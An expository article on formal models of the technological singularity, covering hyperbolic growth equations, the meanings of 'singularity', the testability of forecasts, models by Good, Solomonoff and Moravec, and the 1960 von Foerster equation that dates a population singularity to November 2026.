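# Formal models of the technological singularity and their predictive content

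## The basic concepts of acceleration, singularity and prediction

The technological singularity is a proposed point at which technical progress becomes so fast, or so different in kind, that present models of human affairs stop working. Mathematicians, computer scientists and futurists have discussed the idea since the 1950s, and several have modeled it mathematically. Some models describe a curve of population, output or machine capability that rises to infinity at a finite date. Others describe a series of ever faster modes of growth, a phase transition in society, or a threshold beyond which machines that do research speed up their own improvement. These models describe different events. Some give a date, others give only a condition for the event to occur, and for a few it is hard to name any observation that would count against them. Comparing them requires basic calculus, attention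 to the different meanings of "singularity", and a standard for deciding what a model predicts.

### The growth equation

Many of the models come down to one equation. Let X be whatever is growing, say world population, economic output or the efficiency of AI software, and let its rate of change depend on its present size:

dX/dt = aX^p

Here a is a positive constant and p is the growth exponent, which sets how strongly size feeds back on growth. Doubling X doubles the speed at which X grows if p = 1 and quadruples it if p = 2. The letter used for the exponent varies between authors. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r, which other work on automated AI research uses for a different quantity, the returns to research.

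To solve the equation, divide both sides by X^p and integrate from a starting value X₀ at time zero. For any p other than 1 this gives

X^(1−p) = X₀^(1−p) + (1−p)at

If p is below 1, X grows forever, but only as a power of time, so each doubling takes longer than the one before. The curve is a straight line when p = 0 and a quadratic when p = ½.

If p equals 1, the integral is a logarithm and the solution is the exponential X = X₀e^(at). Every doubling takes the same time, ln 2/a.

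If p is above 1, the factor (1−p) is negative, and it helps to write the solution in terms of reciprocals:

1/X^(p−1) = 1/X₀^(p−1) − (p−1)at

The right-hand side now falls in a straight line until it hits zero, and when the reciprocal of a quantity hits zero the quantity itself is infinite. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the date:

t_c = 1/((p−1) a X₀^(p−1))

X becomes infinite at the critical time t_c, an event called a finite-time singularity. The curve is X = X₀(1 − t/t_c)^(−1/(p−1)), with p > 1. In this hyperbolic growth, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor of 2^(p−1), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and the curve has a vertical asymptote at t_c.

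Take X₀ = 1 and a = 0.05 per year, so that X starts out growing at 5% a year whatever the exponent.

| p | First doubling | X after 20 years | X after 100 years | Critical time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16.6 years | 2.25 | 12 | none |
| 1 | 13.9 years | 2.72 | 148 | none |
| 1.1 | 13.4 years | 2.87 | 1,024 | 200 years |
| 1.5 | 11.7 years | 4.00 | past the asymptote | 40 years |
| 2 | 10 years | infinite | past the asymptote | 20 years |

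When p = 1, the quantity doubles every 13.9 years indefinitely. When p = 2, the doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, so the total time for all the doublings converges to 20 years.

The date of the singularity depends very strongly on p. The product aX₀^(p−1) is the present growth rate, so the critical time is one divided by (p−1) times the present growth rate. Decent statistics are enough to estimate the growth rate, but when p is near 1, a small change in p greatly changes 1/(p−1). Lowering p from 1.10 to 1.05 moves the singularity from 200 years away to 400. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives the same formula for machine intelligence and shows that the waiting time goes to infinity as the exponent falls towards 1 and to zero as the exponent grows without bound. Early data do little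 to narrow down p. After 20 years, the curve for p = 1, which has no singularity, and the curve for p = 1.1, which has one, differ by less than 6%, well within the error of most long historical series.

Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, found that fitting the power law directly to their population and economic series gave many solutions whose errors differed by at most a few per cent. They instead fixed the critical time in advance and checked whether the data fell on a straight line in logarithmic coordinates. For world population they tried 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three captured the acceleration in the later part of the record. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) notes that analyses spanning very long periods can also put wide confidence bounds around the fitted date.

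The exponent also depends on the measure chosen. If one researcher measures X and finds p = 2, another who measures the square of X will find p = 1.5 from the same events. Both will compute the same critical time and agree that p is above 1. Taking logarithms changes the curve more, turning an exponential into a straight line, but a singularity still occurs at the same time because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity. Ord makes this point about measures of AI capability, which have no agreed natural scale.

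### Faster than exponential, but without a date

Within the growth equation, any exponent above 1 produces a singularity, but with other forms of feedback, growth can be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. In the general form dX/dt = f(X), where f is any positive function, X takes time dX/f(X) to grow by a small amount dX. The time needed to grow from X₀ to infinity is therefore the integral of 1/f(X) over that range. If the integral is finite, there is a singularity and the integral gives its date. If it diverges, X remains finite at every date, however fast it grows.

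Ord uses f(X) = X log X as the test case. The solution is an exponential of an exponential, which grows faster than any ordinary exponential. But X never becomes infinite in finite time, because the nth doubling takes a time roughly proportional to 1/n and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … has no limit. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reports a pair of equations from the roboticist Hans Moravec in which slightly stronger feedback changes this outcome. With dX/dt = (1 + log X)X, growth is doubly exponential and X stays finite at all times. Squaring the logarithm gives dX/dt = (1 + (log X)²)X, whose solution, exp(tan t), becomes infinite at t = π/2.

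A rising growth rate is weak evidence for a singularity. A quantity that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after will outgrow any exponential if the pattern continues, yet it will be finite on every future date. Ord draws the stronger conclusion that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor exclude a singularity unless the modeller assumes a form for f, because whether the integral converges depends on f at arbitrarily large X. A modeller who fits dX/dt = aX^p has already assumed such a form, so the resulting date depends as much on that assumption as on the data.

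### What the infinity stands for

Hardly anyone who works with these equations expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual comparison is with the logistic curve, dX/dt = aX(1 − X/K), which starts almost exponentially and levels off at a ceiling K because the factor (1 − X/K) slows growth as X approaches K. The same factor can limit hyperbolic growth. In the example with p = 2, a ceiling of 1,000 keeps X from becoming infinite but barely delays the first hundredfold increase, which takes 19.9 years instead of 19.8. A hyperbola can therefore be a good description for nearly all of the time up to t_c and still be wrong at the end.

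Sandberg compares this with theories of gravity, whose equations also contain singularities. Physicists take these to mark where the theory stops applying, and do not reject the theory because of them. Johansen and Sornette go further and interpret the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime. The mathematics and the finiteness of the world imply that a model must fail before t_c, but they do not imply that something momentous happens when it fails, since growth may simply slow down.

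Some quantities can go to infinity without any dramatic change in the system they describe. Ord's example is the mean time between a system's failures, which grows without limit as the system approaches perfect reliability on some set of tasks, while the share of correct answers rises only to 100%. Kendiukhov distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it becomes infinite in finite time, and argues that the strong kind guarantees every other kind. This argument holds only if the quantity that becomes infinite measures intelligence in general, because an infinite score on a narrow measure, such as time between failures, guarantees very little.

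### Nine meanings of "technological singularity"

The infinite curve is only one meaning of "singularity". Sandberg, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, identified nine meanings in the literature. The last column of the table below groups them by subject.

| Meaning | What happens | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Growth |
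| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology shortens the work of making the next technology | Growth |
| C. Intelligence explosion | Intelligent systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Growth |
| D. Emergence of superintelligence | Minds more capable than human ones come into being | Change of kind |
| E. Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to foresee from present knowledge | Predictability |
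| F. Phase transition | New forms of organisation replace the old | Change of kind |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability until a crisis | Growth, then change of kind |
| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows a logistic curve and passes from speeding up to slowing down | Growth |
| I. Infinite progress | The rate of progress becomes infinite in finite time | Growth |

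Sandberg associates accelerating change with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the intelligence explosion with the statistician I. J. Good, and the prediction horizon with the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. He adds that many writers, including Vinge, mix several meanings. He finds few if any believers in infinite progress.

The meanings of "singularity" are more independent than the shared name suggests. Superintelligence does not require acceleration. If machine ability rises in a straight line and human ability stays constant, machines eventually overtake humans, which may look sudden to people who paid little attention to machines below the human level. The inflexion point is nearly the opposite of infinite progress, since growth begins to slow there.

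A prediction horizon can arise without growth. Sandberg describes a model by Kay Hamacher in which supply and demand repeatedly set a price, and the price moves chaotically for some supply and demand curves. A small error ε in today's figures then grows like εe^(λt), where λ measures how fast nearby paths separate. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, at t = ln(Δ/ε)/λ. Because of the logarithm, measuring ten times more precisely adds only 2.3/λ to the horizon.

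*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) combines several meanings of the singularity, defining it as acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together. It holds that all careful accounts of a singularity occurring by the middle of this century share these features. This definition is simpler than a list of nine meanings, but it excludes people who expect steady acceleration without a discontinuity, whose work makes up a large part of the literature on growth.

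### Phase transitions

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the organisation of a whole system as some quantity passes a critical value. Iron is the standard example. Each of its atoms behaves as a small magnet that tends to line up with its neighbours, while heat disrupts this alignment. Above about 770 °C, the atomic magnets point in all directions and the iron has no magnetism of its own. Below that temperature, they line up and the iron becomes magnetised without an outside field. Temperature is the control parameter, the quantity whose change causes the transition. Magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity whose value shows that the transition has happened. It is zero in the disordered phase and nonzero in the ordered one.

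In the simplest theory, every atom responds to the average alignment m of all the others, which gives m = tanh(mT*/T), where T is the absolute temperature and T* its critical value. Above T* the only solution is m = 0. Below T* a nonzero solution appears, with 17% alignment at 1% below T* and 53% at 10% below. The order parameter therefore grows steeply but continuously from zero. In other transitions it jumps, as the density of water does on boiling, and *Statistical Physics Of Opinion Formation* (2019) uses this jump to distinguish discontinuous transitions from continuous ones.

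Physicists have also applied these methods to societies. *Statistical physics of social dynamics* (2007) uses the Ising model, the textbook model of a magnet, as a simple model of opinion in which each person follows the majority of their contacts. *Sociophysics models inspired by the Ising model* (2025) describes populations that pass from disagreement to consensus as the strength of social influence crosses a threshold. In *Around the gap between sociophysics and sociology* (2007), a physicist objects that a phase transition is well defined only in an infinite system, while societies are finite and never in equilibrium. In some models the apparent critical value drifts to zero or infinity as the population grows, so strictly there is no transition, although the effect may still matter to social science.

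Unlike the growth equation, the equation for the magnet does not contain time. It gives the temperature at which iron loses its magnetism, but the date on which a particular piece loses it depends on when it is heated. Anyone who forecasts a phase transition in society therefore has to name a control parameter, find its critical value and work out how fast the parameter is changing. Johansen and Sornette skip these steps by replacing the distance from the critical temperature with the time remaining until t_c. They later add "log-periodic" oscillations that quicken as t_c approaches. This method produces a date but does not identify which real-world quantity is supposed to have a critical value.

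### What a model forbids

The predictive content of a model is the set of possible observations that it rules out, which is essentially Karl Popper's standard. A claim that acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence will all arrive by 2050 has more content than a claim that at least one of them will, because it can fail in more ways. A forecaster whose growth curve fails can switch to another meaning in Sandberg's table and say that the singularity was always a change of organisation or a horizon. Even if each meaning rules out some observations, a claim that can switch between them rules out far fewer.

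Statements about the singularity differ in how easily they can be proved wrong. Forecasts with a date are the most clearly testable. The best-known example is the "doomsday equation" that three researchers published in 1960, in which world population goes to infinity on 13 November 2026. A forecast is harder to prove wrong if its date has wide error bars, and impossible if the event is undefined.

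A conditional forecast has the form "if p stays above 1, each doubling will take less time than the last". Such a forecast can be wrong only when the condition holds, so testing it requires a way to check the condition separately from the outcome. If the only evidence that p was above 1 is that the doublings got shorter, the forecast is true by definition.

A model can fit past data without being able to forecast. The modeller picks a, p and X₀ so that the curve passes near the points, and with enough adjustable constants some curve nearly always will. A bad fit can still rule out a model, but a good fit shows only that the model is compatible with the record, and many rivals may be compatible too. An out-of-sample test is much more demanding because it compares the fitted curve with data that were not used in the fitting, usually later data. In the worked example, the curves for p = 1 and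 p = 1.1 are almost indistinguishable at 20 years, but they reach 12 and 18 respectively at 50 years and differ by a factor of seven at 100 years. If both were fitted to the first 20 years, later data would show which was wrong.

Every such model breaks down somewhere. Ord argues, reasonably, that a hyperbolic model still succeeds if it holds for a limited period, predicts that period much better than equally simple alternatives, and explains why growth is speeding up. But the modeller needs to say beforehand roughly where the model will break down. Otherwise any departure from the curve can be explained as the expected change of regime, and data that would have refuted the model are counted as evidence for it.

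Some versions of the singularity are hard to test against history, even when they are stated carefully. Past trends in population or output can help test claims of accelerating change, which is supposed to be under way already. Sandberg doubts that such data can be evidence for or against an intelligence explosion or a prediction horizon, because the process behind either may not have started yet.

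## From von Neumann's remark to the first equations for machine intelligence, 1958 to 2003

The word "singularity" entered the discussion of technical progress through an obituary. A year after the mathematician John von Neumann died in February 1957, his friend Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, recalled a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology". Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and it contains no date, mechanism or mention of thinking machines.

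In mathematics, a function of a complex variable has no limit, finite or infinite, near an "essential singularity", and it comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. The hyperbola 1/(t_c − t) instead has a pole at t_c, near which its size grows without limit. Taken literally, then, von Neumann's phrase fits a prediction horizon better than infinite growth, though it would be unwise to rely much on a word from a conversation. Ulam also records that von Neumann guessed most of the course of the Second World War correctly, then wrongly expected another calamity almost immediately.

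Mahendra Prasad has claimed in *AI Magazine* that the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century mathematician, was the first to hypothesise an intelligence explosion and to model it mathematically. The writers who revived the idea in the twentieth century seem to have worked independently of him.

### Good and Vinge

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the modern idea to Alan Turing, who argued in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and to a 1959 paper by I. J. Good. Good described a mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. People could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby for many times the expense, and "the baby Newton and better" for a small percentage more. They would educate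 this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

Good expected an "explosive development in science" to follow. A note defines "explosive" as far faster than ever before in any science, which is still a finite rate. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He also accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought this unlikely.

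The better-known version is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually dated 1965). It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an intelligence explosion would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. In the extracts that organism.earth reproduces, Good considers it "more probable than not" that someone will build the machine within the twentieth century.

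Both of Good's dates passed without an ultraintelligent machine. The missed dates do not refute his argument, which describes what such a machine would do if it were built, regardless of when.

Vernor Vinge attached the word "singularity" to this argument. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first attempt at the subject in print. In that piece, quoted in the dictionary entry *Singularity*, he wrote that once we create intelligences greater than our own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Writing partly as a novelist, he complained that the singularity made it impossible to extrapolate realistically to an interstellar future.

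Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023 without general agreement that anyone had those means, but 2030 has not yet passed. Vinge also listed symptoms that would come first, including technological unemployment and a faster spread of ideas. These are observable, but many kinds of technical change could produce them, so they would be weak evidence for his account in particular.

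### What an equation has to add

Sandberg points out that Vinge's essay contains no quantitative model and restates Good's argument. Vinge does say that more intelligent entities would create their successors "on a still-shorter time scale". But the outcome depends on how much better each machine is than the last and how quickly the design time shrinks, and neither Good nor Vinge specifies these.

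Suppose a machine designs its successor, which designs the next, and so on, and that the first design takes two years.

| Gain in ability per generation | Time per generation | After ten generations | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 50%, 25%, … | 2 years each | 4.8 times the ability, in 20 years | Levels off |
| 100% each | 2 years each | 1,024 times, in 20 years | Exponential growth |
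| 100% each | 2, 1, ⅔, ½, … years | 1,024 times, in 5.9 years | Faster than exponential, always finite |
| 100% each | 2, 1, ½, ¼, … years | 1,024 times, in 4.0 years | Infinite at 4 years |

In every row, each machine designs a better one, as Good's argument requires. Vinge's remark about shorter time scales rules out the first two rows but fits both of the last two. An equation has to specify what determines the size of each gain and the time it takes. It then rules out most of the table and is testable in principle.

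### Solomonoff's model of 1985

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of inductive inference, wrote such an equation between Vinge's two essays. *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) lists milestones from the Dartmouth meeting of 1956 to a machine with many times the capacity of the whole computer science community. Its equations cover the last part of this sequence, after machines have become roughly as capable as human computer scientists.

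Let C be the effective size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with C = 1 at time zero. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at time zero, and let R be the rate of spending on AI machines. R = 1 means that a year's spending at the initial prices buys capacity equal to the human community. Then

C' = Rx

(log x)' = AC

where a dash marks the rate of change. According to the first equation, the community grows as fast as money buys machines. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of computer scientists, human or artificial, working on it.

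To combine them, note that (log x)' is x'/x, so the second equation is x' = ACx. The first gives x = C'/R, and therefore x' = (A/R)CC'. Since CC' is the rate of change of C²/2, integrating from the starting point C = x = 1 yields

x = 1 + (A/2R)(C² − 1)

and substituting this into C' = Rx leaves one equation:

C' = A(C² − 1)/2 + R

When C is large, the C² term dominates and the growth exponent p is 2. Solomonoff derived this hyperbolic growth from the assumptions that machines add to the supply of researchers and that researchers make machines cheaper. For any positive R, C reaches infinity in finite time.

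Solomonoff set A so that a community of constant size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, which makes A = (ln 2)/4 ≈ 0.1733. The time to infinity is the integral of dC/(A(C² − 1)/2 + R) from C = 1 upwards. With k = 2R/A − 1, this is

T = (2/A) · arctan(√k)/√k

when k is positive. When k is negative, its absolute value replaces k and the inverse hyperbolic tangent replaces the arctangent.

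| Spending rate R | Solomonoff's figure | Recomputed from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 years | 4.52 years |
| 0.1 | 11.11 years | 11.00 years |
| 0.01 | 21.51 years | 21.38 years |

Sandberg repeats Solomonoff's figures, but all three are slightly too high. Solomonoff does not describe his method, but solving the equation by computer in steps of a hundredth of a year would produce an error of about this size. The errors do not affect his argument.

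The table also shows that spending has little effect on when the model reaches infinity. Cutting R a hundredfold delays it by only 17 years. When R is very small, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, the time computing takes to become ten times cheaper at the ordinary pace.

Solomonoff used hardware costs to set the starting date for the interval. He guessed that hardware with the power of one human brain cost ten million dollars in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would cost 100 billion. If the cost halves every four years, it falls to about 100 million after forty years, which puts time zero around 2025. Spending ten million dollars a year then makes R = 0.1, and the model reaches infinity about eleven years later, near 2036. These dates account only for hardware, and Solomonoff thought the real bottleneck was a general theory of problem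 solving, which he expected to take one to fifty years.

Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity, because infinities in science, he wrote, usually show that the equations stop being valid near the infinite point. Still, he thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold during the eleven years. In his equation with R = 0.1, C reaches 2 after 5.3 years, 10 after 9.8 years and 100 after 10.9 years, about six weeks before infinity. By then computing power per dollar would be doubling every two weeks. The hundredfold growth therefore depends on the part of the curve where, by his own warning, the equation is least reliable. The early part is a better test. On his dates, the doubling time of computing power per dollar should have fallen from four years to two by around 2030.

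The model still produces a singularity if crowding among researchers weakens the second equation so that progress rises only with the square root of the community. In that case (log x)' = A√C, and the same derivation gives p = 1.5. But if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so that (log x)' = AC/x, then x' = AC, which together with C' = Rx produces only exponential growth. The historical four-year doubling does not settle which version is right, because it fits both the original equation with a constant community and the modified equation with AC/x if the community grew as fast as machines improved.

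Solomonoff called the continued fall in computing costs the critical assumption, and admitted that relying on undiscovered technologies was a matter of faith. He added in an afterthought that his estimate of brain-hardware cost might be three to ten times too low. But he thought he had overestimated the size of machine needed to match the community by at least as much, because the parts of one large machine would work together far better than separate people do.

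### The extropians and the inflexion point

In the 1990s the idea of the singularity drew the most attention from transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome human biological limits, and especially from the extropians, a group associated with the philosopher Max More. In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More credits Vinge's 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime* with popularising the term. The extropians' version differed from Vinge's. Sandberg lists their FAQ among the sources that treat the singularity as an inflexion point, where logistic growth begins to slow.

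Logistic and hyperbolic curves give different forecasts, although both are used to describe a "singularity". On the logistic curve dX/dt = aX(1 − X/K), the amount added each year peaks at the inflexion, where X is half the ceiling K. The percentage growth rate, a(1 − X/K), falls from the start, so a long record of rising percentage growth would count against a single logistic curve. On a hyperbolic curve the percentage rate rises throughout, so a long record of it falling would count against a hyperbola. The logistic transition need not be sudden. With a = 5% a year, X takes 88 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Sandberg describes the transition as brief only in comparison with the whole of history.

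The economist Robin Hanson organised the most systematic discussion of Vinge's idea. He invited comments from Good, Moravec, More and the physicist Freeman Dyson, among others. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes how the invited comments led to two weeks of open debate on the extropians' email list in September 1998. Part of the debate concerned Vinge's horizon, and a contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* suggested that people might predict some simple things about posthumans without understanding their thoughts.

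A commentator in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity* objected that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such terms always exist. The first claim holds only if the resistance grows at least as fast as the feedback. With ordinary friction, the hyperbolic equation becomes dX/dt = aX² − bX, and if X starts above b/a, the feedback outweighs the friction and X still becomes infinite. If the resistive term is −bX³ instead, X levels off at a/b. Supporting the objection therefore requires evidence about how resistance scales, just as predicting a singularity requires evidence about feedback.

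Hanson also asked what it would take for a technology to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) notes that population had been doubling roughly every 70 years, consumption per person every 35 and computing power every two. His model has a slow mode, in which people's impatience limits investment, and a fast mode, in which returns are so high that only total wealth limits it. According to Sandberg's summary, improving technology slowly pushes the economy towards the fast mode, which it might reach near 2150. However, a productive technology is not enough by itself, because the fast mode also requires a finely tuned savings rate and share of investment returns.

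### Moravec's equations of 1999 and 2003

*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models Vinge's argument using "world knowledge", W, and computer speed, V. Moravec assumes that each fixed addition to knowledge multiplies speed by a fixed factor, so V = e^W. While a constant number of people work unaided, knowledge grows steadily, dW/dt = 1, and speed grows exponentially, V = e^t. This is the ordinary, long-running exponential improvement in computing known as Moore's law.

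Now let computers produce the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, so that dW/dt = V. Since V = e^W, the rate of change of V is V times the rate of change of W, which gives

dV/dt = V²

This is the growth equation with p = 2. If the singularity is placed at t = 0, the solution is V = −1/t for negative t.

Sandberg reports a further version that adds the contributions of people and computers, giving dW/dt = 1 + V. Its solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), which is almost the same as the ordinary law, V = e^t, long before t = 0. Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, at t = −ln 2, and V becomes infinite at t = 0. The time between the two, ln 2, is exactly the doubling time under the ordinary law. On Hanson's figure for computing, that is two years, compared with Solomonoff's eleven from a broadly similar idea.

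The speed comes from V = e^W, under which knowledge never becomes less useful for making computers faster. Moravec decided that this was probably far too optimistic and tried weaker functions, many of which still produced singularities. Sandberg describes these functions as concave, but his examples curve upwards. A concave function could not produce a singularity here, because it never outgrows a straight line, and linear feedback gives at most exponential growth.

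Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, replaces the earlier note, which he now calls more confusing. He writes an exponent slightly above 1 as (n+1)/n and solves

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n), with x = 1 at t = 0

The solution, x = (n/(n − t))^n, becomes infinite at t = n. It is the hyperbolic solution of the growth equation with p = 1 + 1/n. Moravec recalls his surprise that merely setting the exponent to 2 produced a singularity. The 2003 equation makes the dependence on the exponent very clear, but it no longer contains anything about computers. It combines knowledge, speed and researchers into the single variable x, and it does not determine the value of n.

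Moravec based his other dates on hardware trends, and they changed over time. In a post titled *Re: Hans Moravec*, the computer scientist Hal Finney (1999) noted that in 1988 Moravec had expected enough computing power for human-level AI in a supercomputer before 2010 and in a personal computer by 2030. In 1999, Moravec expected human-level machines by 2040. Finney had presented similar equations, but in another message in the thread he doubted that knowledge could keep growing in proportion to computing power, because of diminishing returns and the cost of coordinating more computers and people. The reply was harsher and described such exercises as attempts to reinvent fifty years of economic research on growth.

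### Why one power of a logarithm decides the outcome

Moravec, Kurzweil and Vinge discussed these equations together and disagreed about how knowledge feeds back on its own growth. As Sandberg quotes him, Kurzweil found it hard to justify in theory a growth rate equal to the size of knowledge raised to a power above 1. He proposed n log n instead, based on the value of a network with n users. Doubling the number of people on the internet does not double its value to each of them. He thought the value to each user rose with log n, which gives a total of n log n for all n users. Metcalfe's formula, a well-known rule for the value of networks, gives n².

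Used as a feedback term, n² leads to infinity and n log n does not. The boundary lies surprisingly close to Kurzweil's choice. Suppose that

dX/dt = X(log X)^q

and let L = log X. The rate of change of L is (dX/dt)/X, so

dL/dt = L^q

This is the original growth equation with L, the logarithm of X, in place of X and q in place of p. If q = 1, which is Ord's test case X log X, L grows exponentially and both L and X stay finite at every date. If q is above 1, L becomes infinite in finite time, and so does X. X(log X)² therefore has a singularity, and even X(log X)^1.01 would eventually have one.

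Moravec's versions add 1 to the logarithmic term so that growth can start from X = 1, where the logarithm is zero. Their solutions, exp(e^t − 1) and exp(tan t), are very close early on.

| Time t | X with feedback X(1 + log X) | X with feedback X(1 + (log X)²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| 1.3 | 14 | 37 |
| 1.5 | 33 | 1.3 million |
| π/2 ≈ 1.57 | 45 | infinite |

The curve that never reaches infinity is the higher one until t is about 1.12, more than two-thirds of the way to the singularity. Over that stretch, the curves never differ by more than about 22%, although X grows nearly eightfold. Adjusting the constants could bring them even closer. "World knowledge" had no agreed unit, so nobody had a series of measurements precise enough to tell the curves apart.

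Kurzweil suggested that empirical data might be enough to justify a double exponential, the growth he favoured in his law of accelerating returns. He tentatively excluded anything faster because infinite information seemed unlikely. That is a sensible reason to expect the equation to fail eventually, but it does not show that q is 1 over the range in which the equation holds. Moravec had not measured q either, so the two men could agree about every computer built up to then and still disagree about whether the curve reached infinity.

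## The 1960 population equation and its forecast for November 2026

The early equations for machine intelligence were not based on a long series of measurements. Such a series did exist for world population, though it was rough, and *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026* (Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) used it to predict the date of a singularity. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. The article, published in *Science*, is about human population, but its equation is almost the same as the one Moravec wrote for computers in 1999, and its critical time has now passed.

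### Why a larger population might grow faster

The derivation starts from births and deaths. If N is the population, γ the yearly births per person and θ the yearly deaths per person, then

dN/dt = (γ − θ)N = aN

The authors call a the "productivity" of the population. If a is constant, growth is exponential.

Biologists usually let a fall as N rises, because crowding brings competition for food and attracts predators. The simplest choice, a = a₀ − a₁N, gives the logistic curve, which describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes reasonably well. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought people might differ because they can communicate. Animals that cannot form coalitions compete with one another for a limited supply. People can link up until, in the language of game theory, the whole population is a single player with nature as its opponent. Each new member then strengthens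 the coalition, and a rises with N. They tentatively wrote

a = a₀N^(1/k)

Substituting this into the first equation gives dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k), which is the growth equation with p = 1 + 1/k. Since p is above 1 for every positive k, a singularity follows. The solution is

N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where K combines the other constants and t₀ is the critical time, which the authors named "doomsday". The growth rate at any moment is k/(t₀ − t), so it rises without limit as t₀ approaches.

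### Fitting the curve to 24 estimates

The authors found 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, in encyclopaedias, almanacs, demographic books and the yearbooks of international bodies. They discarded figures that they suspected of merely repeating one another. A note adds that they left the year 1958 out of the calculations. They then chose t₀, K and k together by least squares, the method that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

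- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The root mean square deviation of the estimates from the curve is about 7%.

These values make p about 2.01, so the percentage growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the number of people. This dependence is much stronger than the authors had assumed from the coalition argument, when they introduced a as a "weak function" of N. Smith and Moore, who made the model into an exercise for mathematics students, ask whether the fitted exponent turned out to be small, and at 1.01 it did not. The coalition argument implies only that growth should speed up, and the strength of the dependence comes from fitting the data.

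Two of the paper's derived numbers are wrong. The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 times the years left until doomsday, but its formula gives 0.503. It also gives a₀ as 5.5 × 10⁻¹², but the fitted constants imply about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². Neither error affects the curve or the date, which depend only on the three fitted values.

The stated error of 5.5 years deserves more suspicion, because it is valid only if the equation has the right form, and Johansen and Sornette's later fits worked with several different dates. Von Foerster and his colleagues also supported their date by claiming that Charlemagne, given the evidence of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own accuracy at about 10 years. The paper does not include these calculations, and they are not true out-of-sample tests, because von Foerster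 and his colleagues chose the equation after seeing the whole record.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" also extends the curve into the past. The equation gives about 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, and a single "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began by astronomers' estimates. The paper describes such inconsistencies as expected, because the assumption that people communicate loses its meaning in the distant past, but it gives no comparable limit for the future.

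### How literally the authors meant it

Time (1960) reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" in the infinite population the equation predicts and used the equation to draw attention to a warning about accelerating growth. The warning came with a proposal for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat that would hold the population constant by reducing the average family to just over two children. The paper mentions taxes on larger families as one possible means.

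The choice of 13 November was largely a joke. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* converts 2026.87 to that date and calls the 1960 paper's title a public-relations masterpiece. But two decimals cannot identify a single day, since any date from 12 to 16 November rounds to 0.87 of a year, and the error range runs from the spring of 2021 to the spring of 2032. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that von Foerster and his coauthors chose the 13th because it was von Foerster's birthday. This is plausible, though IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that the 1960 paper does not establish the reason.

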